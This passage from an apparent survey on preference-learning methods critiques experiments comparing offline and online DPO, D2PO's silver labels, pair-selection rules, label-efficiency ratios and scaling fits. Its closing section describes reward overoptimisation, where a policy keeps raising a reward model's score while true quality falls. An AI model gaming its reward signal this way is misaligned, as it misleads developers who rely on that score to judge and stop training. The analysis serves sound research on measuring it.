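"Offline" here means that the arm collects all its gold labels before policy training. Online DPO with a static reward model is therefore an offline arm in this table, even though its policy generates new responses throughout training. This arm trained on 64,000 silver labels in every task, at least as many as D2PO, so extra policy training can't explain any advantage D2PO has over it.

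The methods all used the same total number of labels, which is rare in such studies. The labeling schedules are much less realistic, since no team of annotators could judge two pairs, wait for the model to update, and repeat this 2,000 times.

### Results with 50,000 labels

Before testing D2PO, Singhal and colleagues gave each of three methods 50,000 gold labels, all collected before policy training. The table shows the final gold rewards.

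| Method | Unique Nouns | Word Collector | Contrastive Distillation | Math Expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 12.0 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO, static reward model | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| Online DPO, silver labels | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

Online DPO with silver labels performed best on all four tasks. More training alone probably does not explain its lead over offline DPO. If these runs used the usual 64,000 silver pairs, the policy trained on only 28% more pairs than one pass over the 50,000 gold labels would provide.

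Online DPO's lead over PPO comes from comparing arm C with arm B. Both arms used a reward model trained on the gold labels and generated fresh responses, so the result favours DPO's loss. But there are signs that PPO was running badly. Text sampled from OPT-125m is, on average, more probable under OPT-125m than under any other model, so the starting policy's average reward in Contrastive Distillation should be below zero. PPO finished at −0.20, so it may have barely improved.

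The researchers report that the KL penalty and batch size mattered most for stable training, and they settled on batches of 64. They don't describe a separate search for PPO's other settings. In programming experiments by Xu, Fu and colleagues, PPO with batches of 64 did worse than the SFT policy until the team normalised the advantages and enlarged the batches. The 50,000-label table is therefore reasonable evidence that online DPO was easier to get working on these tasks, but weak evidence that its loss uses the labels better.

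### Results on the small budgets

For the smaller budgets, the researchers plotted gold reward on 200 held-out prompts, averaged over three runs, against the number of gold labels. Both methods that collected gold labels during training did much better than either offline DPO or online DPO with a static reward model.

The difference between the two leading methods, D2PO and online DPO with gold labels, was smaller and varied by task. D2PO reached a higher reward on Word Collector and Contrastive Distillation, reached the plateau with fewer labels on Unique Nouns, and had no clear advantage on Math Expressions.

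Singhal and colleagues expected a reward model to help because learning to judge responses should take less data than learning to write them, an idea Swamy and colleagues later developed. The Math result fits this idea, since checking a line of arithmetic takes about as much calculation as writing it. The Contrastive Distillation result fits less well, because D2PO helped there even though the reward model has to estimate how probable a response is under two language models, which is not a simple rule to learn.

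PPO seems to be missing from this part of the experiment. The paper's list of arms includes PPO with both a static and an updated reward model (B and F in the earlier scheme), but the small-budget figure's caption lists only offline DPO, the two versions of online DPO and D2PO, and the discussion gives no PPO result. The abstract's claim that silver labelling works better with DPO than with traditional PPO therefore rests on the 50,000-label table. The reported results don't show how PPO would do with 3,600 labels, or whether updating its reward model would help.

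The horizontal axis also leaves out the 1,600 initial labels. On Unique Nouns, they make up 62% of the total budget. The paper's best-known result, 100 labels against 300, becomes 1,700 against 1,900 once the initial labels are included.

The paper also seems to name the wrong task for that result. According to the text, both methods reached a reward of about 35 on Word Collector, with 100 labels for D2PO and 300 for online DPO with gold labels. But a Word Collector response can score at most 30, and in the researchers' tuning runs, online DPO finished at 16.2 on that task after 4,000 labels. The sentence probably describes Unique Nouns, where 35 is a plausible score. Online DPO with silver labels reached 33.2 there in the 50,000-label test, and two of the example responses score 35 and 40. The same claim appears in the paper's first version. The threefold saving may well be real, but it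 is safer not to attribute it to Word Collector.

### Whose text the offline methods learned from

On Word Collector and Unique Nouns, the offline arms had a disadvantage unrelated to when the labels arrived. Singhal, Lambert and colleagues published their code with instructions for building a preference set for these tasks by taking response pairs from UltraFeedback and rescoring them with the new gold function. The resulting labels are correct for the task, but chatbots wrote the responses. The policy was OPT-125m, not fine-tuned to answer questions, so offline DPO was adjusting the probabilities of text that the model would almost never write.

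The online arms started with 1,600 pairs of the same kind and then switched to the policy's own responses, so these two tasks needed the own-samples control (A-own) described earlier.

Contrastive Distillation nearly has this control, because OPT-125m generated its initial pairs. Online gold labels still gave the best results there. This is evidence that timing matters too, but it comes from a single, unusual task.

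It is unsettled how much training on other models' text hurts in general. Lambert, a co-author of the D2PO paper, describes a change in practice in a later chapter of the RLHF textbook. Work on Tülu 3 in 2024 suggested that preference data should include some of the model's own responses. In 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 were instead trained on pairs with one response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the other from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. The theory is that the difference between the two responses matters more than which model wrote them. That may work for a capable chatbot, which can already write something like either response, but it is less likely to work for OPT-125m.

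### Why the number of updates couldn't be matched

In Word Collector, D2PO's policy trained on 64,000 silver-labelled pairs, while online DPO had only 4,000 new gold labels. Repeating each batch of gold labels narrows this gap, but in the earlier table, more than four passes lowered the reward and 16 ruined it. Singhal and colleagues settled on four passes, which gave online DPO's policy 16,000 training examples, a quarter as many as D2PO's silver pairs.

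They also tried replaying older gold pairs, in case variety was what the repeated batches lacked.

| Training data for online DPO, 4,000 new gold labels | Training examples | Final gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes over each new batch | 16,000 | 16.2 |
| Two older pairs for each new one, from the last 128 | 12,000 | 14.5 |
| Two older pairs for each new one, from the last 512 | 12,000 | 12.1 |
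| Four older pairs for each new one, from the last 128 | 20,000 | 11.2 |

With two older pairs for each new one, replay from the last 128 beat a single pass (12.1) but not four passes, and replay from the last 512 gave no gain over a single pass. With four older pairs for each new one, the reward was lower than with a single pass. So old gold labels were a poor substitute for more labels on new responses, at least with these settings. The policy's learning rate was the same throughout. Sixteen passes might not have collapsed at a lower rate, and a thorough search would have varied the learning rate and the number of passes together.

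For a developer with expensive labels and cheap computing, the mismatch isn't a flaw, since the gold-only arm was given a fair chance to train for more passes. It matters more for explaining the result, because D2PO's lead could come from four times as much training on fresh text, even if many of the silver labels were wrong.

Tuning online DPO took 32,000 gold labels, with 4,000 new ones for each of the eight reported configurations, including the repeated passes and the replay runs. These labels were free because a program made them by counting words, but a developer paying people for labels would have spent eight times the online budget on choosing the number of passes.

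D2PO and online DPO with gold labels also ended with KL divergences from the starting policy of the same order of magnitude, although the divergence grew differently during training. That makes it less likely that D2PO did better simply because its policy moved much further.

### How the reward model's accuracy changed

The researchers next measured how often a reward model agreed with the gold source on pairs of responses from the current policy, excluding ties. They started with the static reward model trained on 50,000 labels. Its accuracy generally fell during online DPO, most clearly on Word Collector and Math Expressions, and at some points was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

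One explanation is the loss of accuracy on new kinds of response, described earlier. Another is that the comparisons get harder as the policy improves. In Math Expressions, online DPO reached −3.5 with this reward model, by far the best result in the 50,000-label table, so many of the late comparisons were probably between two nearly correct answers.

A second measurement partly controls for this. Singhal and colleagues tested three reward functions on equally difficult pairs of responses from the D2PO runs: the updated reward model, the initial reward model, and the policy's implicit reward. The updated reward model stayed better than chance and sometimes improved during training, while the other two often lagged behind.

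The initial reward model was trained on only 1,600 labels, though, and the updated one on up to 4,000 more, so the updated model had more data as well as newer data. The decline of the 50,000-label model suggests that quantity alone isn't enough. A cleaner test would train both reward models on the same number of labels and evaluate them on the same responses.

The policy was less accurate than the reward model, even though it had trained on the same gold labels plus all the silver ones. If its accuracy on its own responses had already matched the reward model's, it could have learned little from the silver labels.

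### Other judges in place of the reward model

The researchers tried two alternatives to an ordinary reward model for producing D2PO's silver labels. One was a separate copy of the language model, trained with DPO on the gold labels only, whose implicit reward labeled the pairs. The other was the policy's own implicit reward, so a single model both generated the responses and labeled the pairs.

The separate DPO judge did about as well as the reward model overall. The policy was a much worse judge of its own outputs. With the policy as judge, training failed to converge on Unique Nouns and Math Expressions and did poorly on Word Collector. This is probably because training the policy on a wrong silver label also trains the judge, making it more likely to repeat the mistake. Keeping the judge separate and training it only on gold labels seems to matter more than whether it is a reward model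 or a DPO model.

Self-judging did best on Contrastive Distillation. The gold reward there is a difference between two log-probabilities, much like DPO's implicit reward, so it may be unusually easy for the policy to represent.

A small follow-up test compared how quickly the two kinds of separate judge adapt. The researchers took responses from the first 6.25% of D2PO training, trained each judge on 5 or 50 new gold labels, and tested it on 250 other pairs from the same period. Each result is an average over several random training sets.

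| Judge | New labels | Word Collector | Contrastive Distillation | Unique Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 56% | 44% | 54% |
| DPO | 5 | 56% | 44% | 54% |
| DPO | 50 | 56.5% | 44% | 54% |
| Reward model | 0 | 60% | 43% | 48% |
| Reward model | 5 | 61% | 57% | 56.5% |
| Reward model | 50 | 62% | 57% | 56% |

Five labels raised the reward model's accuracy on Contrastive Distillation from below chance to 57%. With 250 test pairs, the margin of error is about six points either way, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The DPO judge hardly changed, even with 50 labels. Its updates may have been too small to alter many decisions, since the same kind of judge worked well over full D2PO runs. Singhal and colleagues describe this test as initial evidence, and the results don't support much more than that.

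### The chat experiments

In one chat run, GPT-4 was the gold source and supplied 500 labels during training, at a cost of $60, or 12 cents each. These came in five rounds of 100, with 1,280 pairs of responses in each round. This is the only schedule in the paper that human annotators could realistically follow. The other run used the Eurus reward model as the gold source and collected 3,000 labels, ten at a time. (The figure's caption gives 500 for this run too.)

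D2PO reached a higher gold reward than the alternatives with both gold sources, Eurus and GPT-4. The Eurus result is more reliable because the researchers measured it on 200 fixed prompts. For GPT-4, they plotted a moving average of the scores collected during training. If D2PO chose its pairs by how close their reward model scores were, as it did in most tasks, the GPT-4 scores don't come from a random sample of its responses.

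The researchers also tested the chat models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares their answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and the score corrects for answer length. The first version of the paper has the clearest table.

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.34% |
| Online DPO, static reward model | 8.10% |
| Online DPO, gold labels from GPT-4 | 6.37% |
| D2PO, gold labels from GPT-4 | 8.26% |
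| Online DPO, gold labels from Eurus | 10.43% |
| D2PO, gold labels from Eurus | 6.34% |

On AlpacaEval, D2PO beat online DPO by two points with GPT-4's labels but lost by four with Eurus's labels, even though its Eurus reward was higher. Two of the five trained models scored a point below the starting model, although the paper says that performance did not degrade. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a one-point drop could be chance, but the four-point gap is less likely to be.

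One possible reason is that Eurus and the AlpacaEval judge reward different qualities, and D2PO was better at raising the Eurus score. That counts as a success when Eurus is defined as the gold source. But a developer who uses a reward model as a cheap substitute for human labelers would then be worse off with the method that raises the reward model's score more efficiently.

A later rerun was inconclusive. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) compared D2PO with online DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a small public reward model to label the data for online DPO. After three rounds, D2PO scored 22.03 on AlpacaEval and online DPO scored 22.19. Both scores are below the 22.92 reported for the model before training, and another table in the paper lists online DPO at 33.17, so it is hard to know what the near-tie means. The label budgets weren't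 matched either, because the public reward model had already been trained on other people's labels.

### Which results hold up

Most of these problems don't remove the advantage of labelling the policy's own responses. On Word Collector, online DPO with gold labels reached 16.2 with 5,600 labels in total, while online DPO with a static reward model reached 7.8 with 50,000. Even the version with one pass per batch, which needed no tuning of the number of passes, reached 12.1. Neither the omitted 1,600 labels nor a few tuning runs could explain a ninefold difference in labels.

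The static reward model learned from other models' text, so it is less certain how much of this depends on collecting the labels during training. Besides Contrastive Distillation, the best support for the idea that this timing matters comes from the protein experiment in *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget*, where the offline arm used the original model's samples and still gained almost nothing from a larger budget.

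The case for adding silver labels is weaker. D2PO did better on three artificial tasks and in both chat runs, but the artificial tasks used a very small model, and the AlpacaEval scores are mixed. The 2024 result is promising but needed a larger test, which Asghari and colleagues' 2026 study of updated reward models provides.

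## Updating the reward model and choosing which pairs to label

In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an updated reward model at a much larger scale than D2PO, with a 9-billion-parameter policy and up to 200,000 labels. Their best method also chooses which pairs to label, so the main label saving they report combines the effects of both changes.

### Simulated labels at a larger scale

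The policy was a supervised fine-tuned Gemma model. The 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, summarisation, mathematics and other everyday requests. Each prompt could receive one label.

The gold labels come from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on human feedback. It scores both responses, and the label is drawn at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The labels are noisy, like human labels, but the noise exactly follows the formula built into the trained reward models, so the simulation has no cyclic preferences and no annotators with opposite tastes.

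For evaluation, the same simulator compared the trained policy's responses with the SFT policy's on 1,000 held-out prompts. The win rate is the average probability it assigned to the trained policy's response being preferred.

Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms. Labels arrive in batches of 64, one per prompt.

| Algorithm | Source of the labelled responses | Reward model | Choice of pair |
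|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | SFT policy | Trained once, on all the labels | Random |
| Periodic | Latest policy, replaced every 400 batches | Retrained from its starting point every 400 batches, on all labels so far | Random |
| Online | Current policy | Updated after every batch | Two of 16 responses, at random |
| Information-directed | Current policy | Updated after every batch | The two of 16 responses whose comparison is most uncertain |

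### The policy update and its small nudge

None of the four algorithms uses DPO or PPO. They use a variant of REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, which raises or lowers a response's log-probability in proportion to a reward signal. For a response $y$ compared with $y'$, the online version changes the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\Big(p(y \text{ beats } y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta\,\nabla\,\text{KL}(\bar{\pi} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

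Here $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that $y$ wins. The KL term, computed token by token, keeps the policy near an "anchor", $\bar{\pi}$, whose parameters are a running average of the policy's. Asghari and colleagues call the small positive number $\epsilon$ an affirmative nudge.

Every pair enters the update in both orders. If the reward model gives one response a 73% chance of winning, the signals without the nudge are +0.23 for that response and −0.23 for the other. Adding a nudge $\epsilon$ of 0.05 (an invented value) changes them to +0.28 and −0.18, so the update raises the better response more than it lowers the worse one.

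Without the nudge, online training improved the policy for a while, but then the policy collapsed. Keeping a checkpoint from before the collapse avoided the worst of the damage, and a lower learning rate delayed the collapse, but both gave a worse policy than the nudge did.

Asghari and colleagues don't explain why the nudge works. Its effect is a little surprising, because in textbook REINFORCE, adding a constant to every signal has no effect on average: a policy can't make everything it writes more likely at once. But this policy samples only from the five most likely tokens at each step, so rewarding whatever it writes moves probability towards those tokens and away from the thousands it never samples. Lowering the probability of losing responses can do the reverse and move probability onto text that nobody has judged, much like the drift in offline DPO. The nudge may prevent that, but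 the researchers didn't test this explanation.

### What fewer than 20,000 labels achieved

The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The periodic and online methods also did much better than offline training, but not as well as the information-directed one.

The team's best method without a reward model beat offline training but not the online method. This result agrees with D2PO's advantage over online DPO with gold labels, and the team obtained it with a much larger policy and a broad set of prompts.

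The tenfold saving came from updating both models after each of about 312 batches, a schedule as impractical for human annotators as D2PO's. The periodic method is closer to what a company could do, since 200,000 labels would take about eight rounds. But annotators don't see a new policy's responses until they have provided 25,600 labels, and until then the method is identical to offline training. The comparison at 20,000 labels therefore can't show how many labels a few large rounds would save.

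### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also project that one million labels with their method would match one billion with offline training. This is an extrapolation, which they obtained by fitting the following curve to each method's win rate, $w$, after $n$ labels:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The number $a$ is how many labels the policy needs to match the SFT policy, since $w(a) = 0.5$. The exponent $b$ sets how quickly the loss rate falls as labels are added. Ten times as many labels cut the loss rate by about a fifth when $b = 0.1$ and by about two fifths when $b = 0.22$.

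If the new method has the larger exponent, its advantage keeps growing. For example, suppose both methods lose 30% of comparisons at the point where the saving is tenfold, and the exponents are 0.22 for the new method and 0.1 for offline training. These inputs are invented, but they give savings close to the published ones.

| Labels, new method | Loss rate | Labels offline training would need | Saving |
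|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30% | 200,000 | 10-fold |
| 200,000 | 18% | 32 million | 158-fold |
| 1 million | 13% | 1.1 billion | 1,100-fold |

The last figure is very sensitive to the exponents. If the offline exponent were 0.12 instead of 0.1, the saving at a million labels would be about 260-fold. The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as the longest run.

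The curve also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% win rate on a prompt requires a score 4.6 points above the SFT policy's, and a 9-billion-parameter model may not be able to improve that much on every request. If the new method's win rate levelled off first, the saving would stop growing and then shrink. The tenfold saving doesn't depend on these assumptions, because it comes from the measured win rates.

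### What the four algorithms isolate

Going from offline to online training changes when the labels arrive, but it also changes how much the policy learns from each label.

| For every 64 labels | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the policy update | 64 | 128, half of them unlabelled |
| Responses sampled per prompt for the update | 2 | 16 |
| Ordered pairs in the policy update | 128 | 512 |
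| Affirmative nudge | No | Yes |

Most of the online pairs also match a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one from the 16, so they probably differ more in quality than the offline arm's random pairs. The offline arm could use 16 responses, extra prompts and the nudge without any extra labels. The study doesn't include such a run, which would show how much of the advantage comes from the timing of the labels.

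The difference between online and information-directed training is easier to interpret, because the main change is which pair is labeled. Information-directed training also replaces the reward model's output layer with a small network that has two hidden layers, but Asghari and colleagues found that this change didn't help the other algorithms. The policy update probably also uses the selected pair, as the online method's update uses the random pair, so selection may help the policy directly as well as through the reward model.

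The tenfold figure compares the first algorithm with the last, so it includes the effect of all these changes. It also doesn't rank PPO or offline DPO. Like PPO with a static reward model, the offline arm trains on a frozen reward model's judgements of fresh responses, but it has no value model and doesn't use PPO's limit on each update. A well-tuned PPO or DPO might do better or worse with the same 200,000 labels.

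### Choosing pairs by disagreement

The most useful pair to label is one whose outcome is hard to predict and whose label the reward model would learn from. Some pairs meet only the first condition. For example, two nearly identical responses are impossible to rank with confidence, but a label on them is nearly random, so the reward model would learn little from it.

To tell the cases apart, Asghari and colleagues add 100 small networks to the reward model, each starting from different random weights and trained on the same labels. The networks tend to make similar predictions where the labels provide enough evidence to determine the answer. The 16 responses to a prompt form 120 possible pairs, and the algorithm sends the annotator the pair whose predicted win probability varies most across the networks.

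Here is an invented example with only four networks.

| Pair | Predicted chance that the first response wins | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, worded differently | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Different answers | 0.90, 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| One clearly better answer | 0.95, 0.95, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.0025 |

The rule picks the pair with different answers. Singhal and colleagues' confidence sampling, which picks the pair with the closest scores, can't distinguish the top two rows. This may be one reason it did no better than random choice.

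In one of the study's examples, the prompt asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral." The networks had not yet been trained on any labels, so their disagreement came from their random starting weights. Early in a run, the rule may just be picking responses that differ from each other.

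*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines disagreement between reward networks with a search for good responses. Its method, SEA, keeps 20 small reward networks and samples 20 responses per prompt. It picks one network at random and takes the response that network scores highest, an approach called Thompson sampling. The second response is the one whose predicted result against the first varies most across the networks.

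In tests on Reddit summaries, SEA needed one-fifth to one-half as many labels as online DPO with ordinary pairs to reach the same win rates. The tests used policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and 50,000 labels from a public 8-billion-parameter reward model.

Pair selection accounts for only part of SEA's advantage over the online DPO baseline. After the first 1,000 samples, SEA's reward networks label about 30% of the policy's training pairs, and the baseline has none of these "silver" labels. In a test that removed one component at a time from the 1-billion-parameter version, selection alone helped, and adding silver labels helped further.

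Liu and colleagues also tried choosing both responses purely for disagreement, which is close to the information-directed rule. The final policy learned more slowly than it did with SEA's rule, so the information-directed method may have room for improvement, although this comparison used only the smallest policy.

The best rule for choosing pairs also depends on who labels them. Paid annotators can judge a strange response without harm, but a user asked to compare two answers wants both to be good. Choosing each response because some network scored it highest gave the best responses during data collection, but the policy learned less from the labels.

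### Selection rules built on DPO

DPO's implicit reward can also guide the choice of pairs. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) first pick prompts on which the policy's responses vary widely, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Choosing large gaps is the opposite of confidence sampling. They reason that a pair the model has ranked confidently but wrongly produces a large DPO update.

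The weight of each pair in the DPO update shows when that can work. The weight is one minus the probability the model gave to the response that won. If the model gave one response a 95% chance, the weight is 0.95 when the label disagrees and 0.05 when it agrees. If the model is right on 95% of such pairs, their average weight is 0.095, while a pair it rates at 50% each way always has a weight of 0.5. By weight alone, the confident pairs are better only if the model is wrong about more than half of them, but they may still produce larger updates if their responses differ more.

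Muldrew and colleagues report average gains in win rate of 1% to 6% over random choice, using models of about 1 billion parameters and labels from GPT-4. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) takes the more conventional view that a predicted probability near 0 or 1 means the model can already predict the label correctly.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, look at how a label would change the model. For each pair they compute the gradient of the implicit reward gap, written $g$, and choose the pair with the highest

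$$\sqrt{g^{\top} V^{-1} g}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{labelled pairs}} g\,g^{\top}$$

The matrix $V$ records the directions in which earlier labels have moved the model. Suppose there are only two directions, $\lambda$ is 1, and nine labelled pairs all have a gradient of length 1 in the first direction. A tenth pair with the same gradient scores $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, while a pair with a gradient of length 1 in the second direction scores 1. Real gradients have millions of entries, so the method compresses each one to 8,192 numbers.

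In each round, Lin and colleagues chose 50 pairs from 3,000 candidates. A public reward model labeled the pairs and scored the results. ActiveDPO generally produced the highest rewards on summaries and long answers, with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On one task, though, the methods' rewards were nearly equal by the last round. The largest-gap rule did worse than random choice on Llama-2-7B.

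The paper says the arms differ only in how they select pairs, which is the right design. But one baseline doesn't follow this design, because it keeps choosing from old responses while the others generate new ones.

Another of their experiments suggests that labels chosen to suit one model may be less useful for training the next. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different sets of examples, then trained both versions with DPO on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that gave one version its best win rate gave the other its worst.

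*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) uses the labels collected so far to add a bonus for uncertain responses. This method outperformed strong baselines on several benchmarks.

### When random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tested the largest-gap rule with online DPO on newer models and found almost no benefit. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's win rate against its SFT version after training on labels from three GPT-5 models, averaged over three runs. The model that provided the labels also judged the results.

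| Annotator | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |

Training on selected pairs barely changed the win rate or made it slightly worse. This result is consistent with the weakness in the rule described above and with Liu and colleagues' tests, where the same rule helped a 1-billion-parameter policy but gave almost no advantage at 6.9 billion. It is weaker evidence about rules based on ensemble disagreement, which the study didn't test.

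Selecting pairs did not consistently protect general ability. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with one of the reward models, its average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points with random pairs and held steady with selected ones. But when Llama-3.2-3B was trained on general instructions with another reward model, it lost 9.4 points with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones. Scores varied greatly between runs, so one or two failed runs probably account for both results.

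The selection rule also lengthened each cycle of labelling and training from 9 seconds to 181. The extra three minutes per batch matter when a program provides the labels, but are negligible with human annotators, who might need that long for a single comparison.

### Choosing pairs before any labels arrive

The methods so far use earlier labels, or at least the changing policy, to choose the next pairs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* instead proposes choosing all the pairs in advance, which suits offline DPO and lets the developer send them to annotators at once. The developer generates a large pool of responses from the reference policy, then decides how to divide the label budget among the possible pairs.

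For large enough label budgets and under fairly strong assumptions, the paper proves that the final policy's shortfall is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\text{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels. The matrix $I$ measures how much an error in each direction of the model's parameters would worsen the policy, and $\Sigma_D$ measures how much information the chosen pairs give about each direction. The dagger marks a generalised inverse.

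Suppose there are two directions, errors in the first matter four times as much as errors in the second, and each label informs only one direction. If a share $s$ of the labels goes to the first direction, the trace is $4/s + 1/(1-s)$. An even split gives 10. Giving two thirds of the labels to the first direction gives 9, the minimum, so the developer needs 10% fewer labels to match the accuracy of an even split. The best design depends on the policy that training is meant to find, so the practical method uses the reference policy instead.

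In one test, GPT-2-large trained on 175 pairs to write positive film reviews. Choosing the prompts with this method, or choosing pairs from eight responses per prompt, gave a better trade-off between reward and KL than taking arbitrary pairs. In another test, Pythia-2.8B trained on 80,400 or 96,480 of Anthropic's human-labelled comparisons, and GPT-4.1 preferred the model trained on selected comparisons to the one trained on arbitrary comparisons. Both language-model tests used arbitrary pairs as the only baseline, so they don't show how the method compares with other selection rules.

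### Keeping selection separate from the training method

Offline DPO can also choose which pairs to label, so selection isn't unique to online training. A fair comparison must either allow selection in every arm or treat it as a separate factor and test each method with and without it.

In an invented example, offline training wins 60% of comparisons with random pairs and 64% with selected pairs, while online training wins 66% and 70%. Someone who tests only offline training with random pairs and online training with selected pairs will find a ten-point lead and may credit all of it to online training, although four of those points come from selection. Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving comes from this kind of comparison. They also test online training with random pairs, but not offline training with selected pairs.

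The arms don't all need the same rule for choosing pairs. Offline DPO has to choose without feedback, while an online method can use earlier labels, which is a real advantage of collecting labels in rounds. But every arm should have the same number of candidate responses per prompt. An ensemble trained on gold labels is itself a reward model, so an arm meant to work without one, such as D in the earlier table, can use the ensemble to choose pairs but not to label them. If the experimenter can do only one run per method, random pairs in every arm are the safest choice.

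## How to measure which method used its labels better

After training every arm at several budgets, the experimenter can plot each one's performance against its number of gold labels, $P$. These label curves show the gain at equal $P$, such as a win rate two points higher with 8,000 labels. They also show the label-efficiency ratio, which is how many times as many labels the weaker method needs to perform as well as the stronger one. A modest gain at equal $P$ can correspond to a very large label-efficiency ratio.

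### Small gaps and large ratios

Here are two invented label curves, giving win rates against the SFT policy.

| Gold labels | Offline DPO | Online DPO, gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55% | 52% |
| 2,000 | 60% | 60% |
| 4,000 | 63% | 64% |
| 8,000 | 64% | 66% |
| 16,000 | 65% | 67% |
| 32,000 | 66% | 68% |

The label ratio is the number of labels the trailing method needs to match the leader, divided by the number the leader used. With 8,000 labels, online DPO reaches 66% and leads offline DPO by two points. Offline DPO needs 32,000 labels to reach 66%, so the ratio is 4. With 1,000 labels, online DPO trails by three points but would need only about 300 more labels to close the gap, so the ratio is 1.3. The ratio is large where extra labels barely improve the trailing method. Online DPO overtakes offline DPO at 2,000 labels, so the better method depends on the budget.

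A developer with a fixed budget needs to know the gain at that budget. The ratio is more useful for deciding how many labels to buy. However, computing it requires either running the weaker method on far more labels or extrapolating, as Asghari and colleagues did for their thousandfold projection.

Label curves can be very flat in practice. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They used each reward model to pick the best of $N$ responses from a fixed policy, and chose the $N$ that gave the highest gold reward. The gain grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log P}$, where $P$ is the number of labels. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line.

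Their theory treats the rewards of possible responses as random draws from a bell curve. The best of $n$ draws is typically about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations above the average. Since $P$ comparisons involve at most $2P$ responses, they can't identify a response better than the best of $2P$ draws. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log P}$, going from 3,000 to 30,000 labels would raise it by only 13%. A method with a 13% larger gain at 3,000 labels would therefore count as needing a tenth as many labels. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the real percentage will differ.

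The study trained no policies. It used 300 pairs per prompt and added labels by adding prompts, so 3,000 labels covered only ten prompts. The theory also assumes that the choice of which responses to compare doesn't depend on earlier labels, so it doesn't apply to online methods.

Label curves can be flat at the start too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but making four passes over the same ones didn't. A tie between two reward-model methods at a very small $P$ may therefore only mean that neither reward model has learned much, though newer models may need fewer labels.

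### Rewards that rise and then fall

When a policy trains against a reward model, the gold reward usually rises and then falls, while the reward model's own score keeps rising. This is called overoptimisation. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, researchers at OpenAI measured it by running PPO against reward models trained on a larger gold model's labels. With $d$ as the square root of the KL from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward followed

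$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly the reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it later. (This $\beta$ is not the penalty strength in DPO and PPO.) The reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gain is back to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, where the KL is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

Suppose two methods both have $\alpha = 1$, but $\beta$ is 0.40 for the first and 0.35 for the second.

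| KL from the starting policy | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.71 | 1.89 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 2.13 |
| 41 | 1.65 | 2.24 |
| 150 | −0.03 | 1.51 |

The second method is better at every KL. But if the first run ends at a KL of 20 and the second at 150, their final checkpoints score 1.79 and 1.51, so comparing only final checkpoints would rank the worse method higher.

Something similar happened when Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used online DPO to train a 4-billion-parameter policy to write stories in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. The silver labels came from a judge, a language model that reasons before choosing the better story. One run used a judge trained for this task and another used an off-the-shelf judge. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge rated both policies every ten steps on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

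| Training step | Policy with the trained judge | Policy with the off-the-shelf judge |
|---|---|---|
| Each run's best | 803 | 542 |
| 450 | 577 | 414 |
| 460 | 501 | 542 |

Stopping ten steps later would have reversed the result. Between steps 320 and 460, the first policy's gold rating fell by 301 points, so by the gold judge's standards its best checkpoint would beat its last about 85% of the time. Over the same steps, its own judge's rating of it rose from 1,808 to 1,972, so a developer couldn't have used that rating to decide when to stop.

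Offline DPO has the same problem even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula above also fits DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward.

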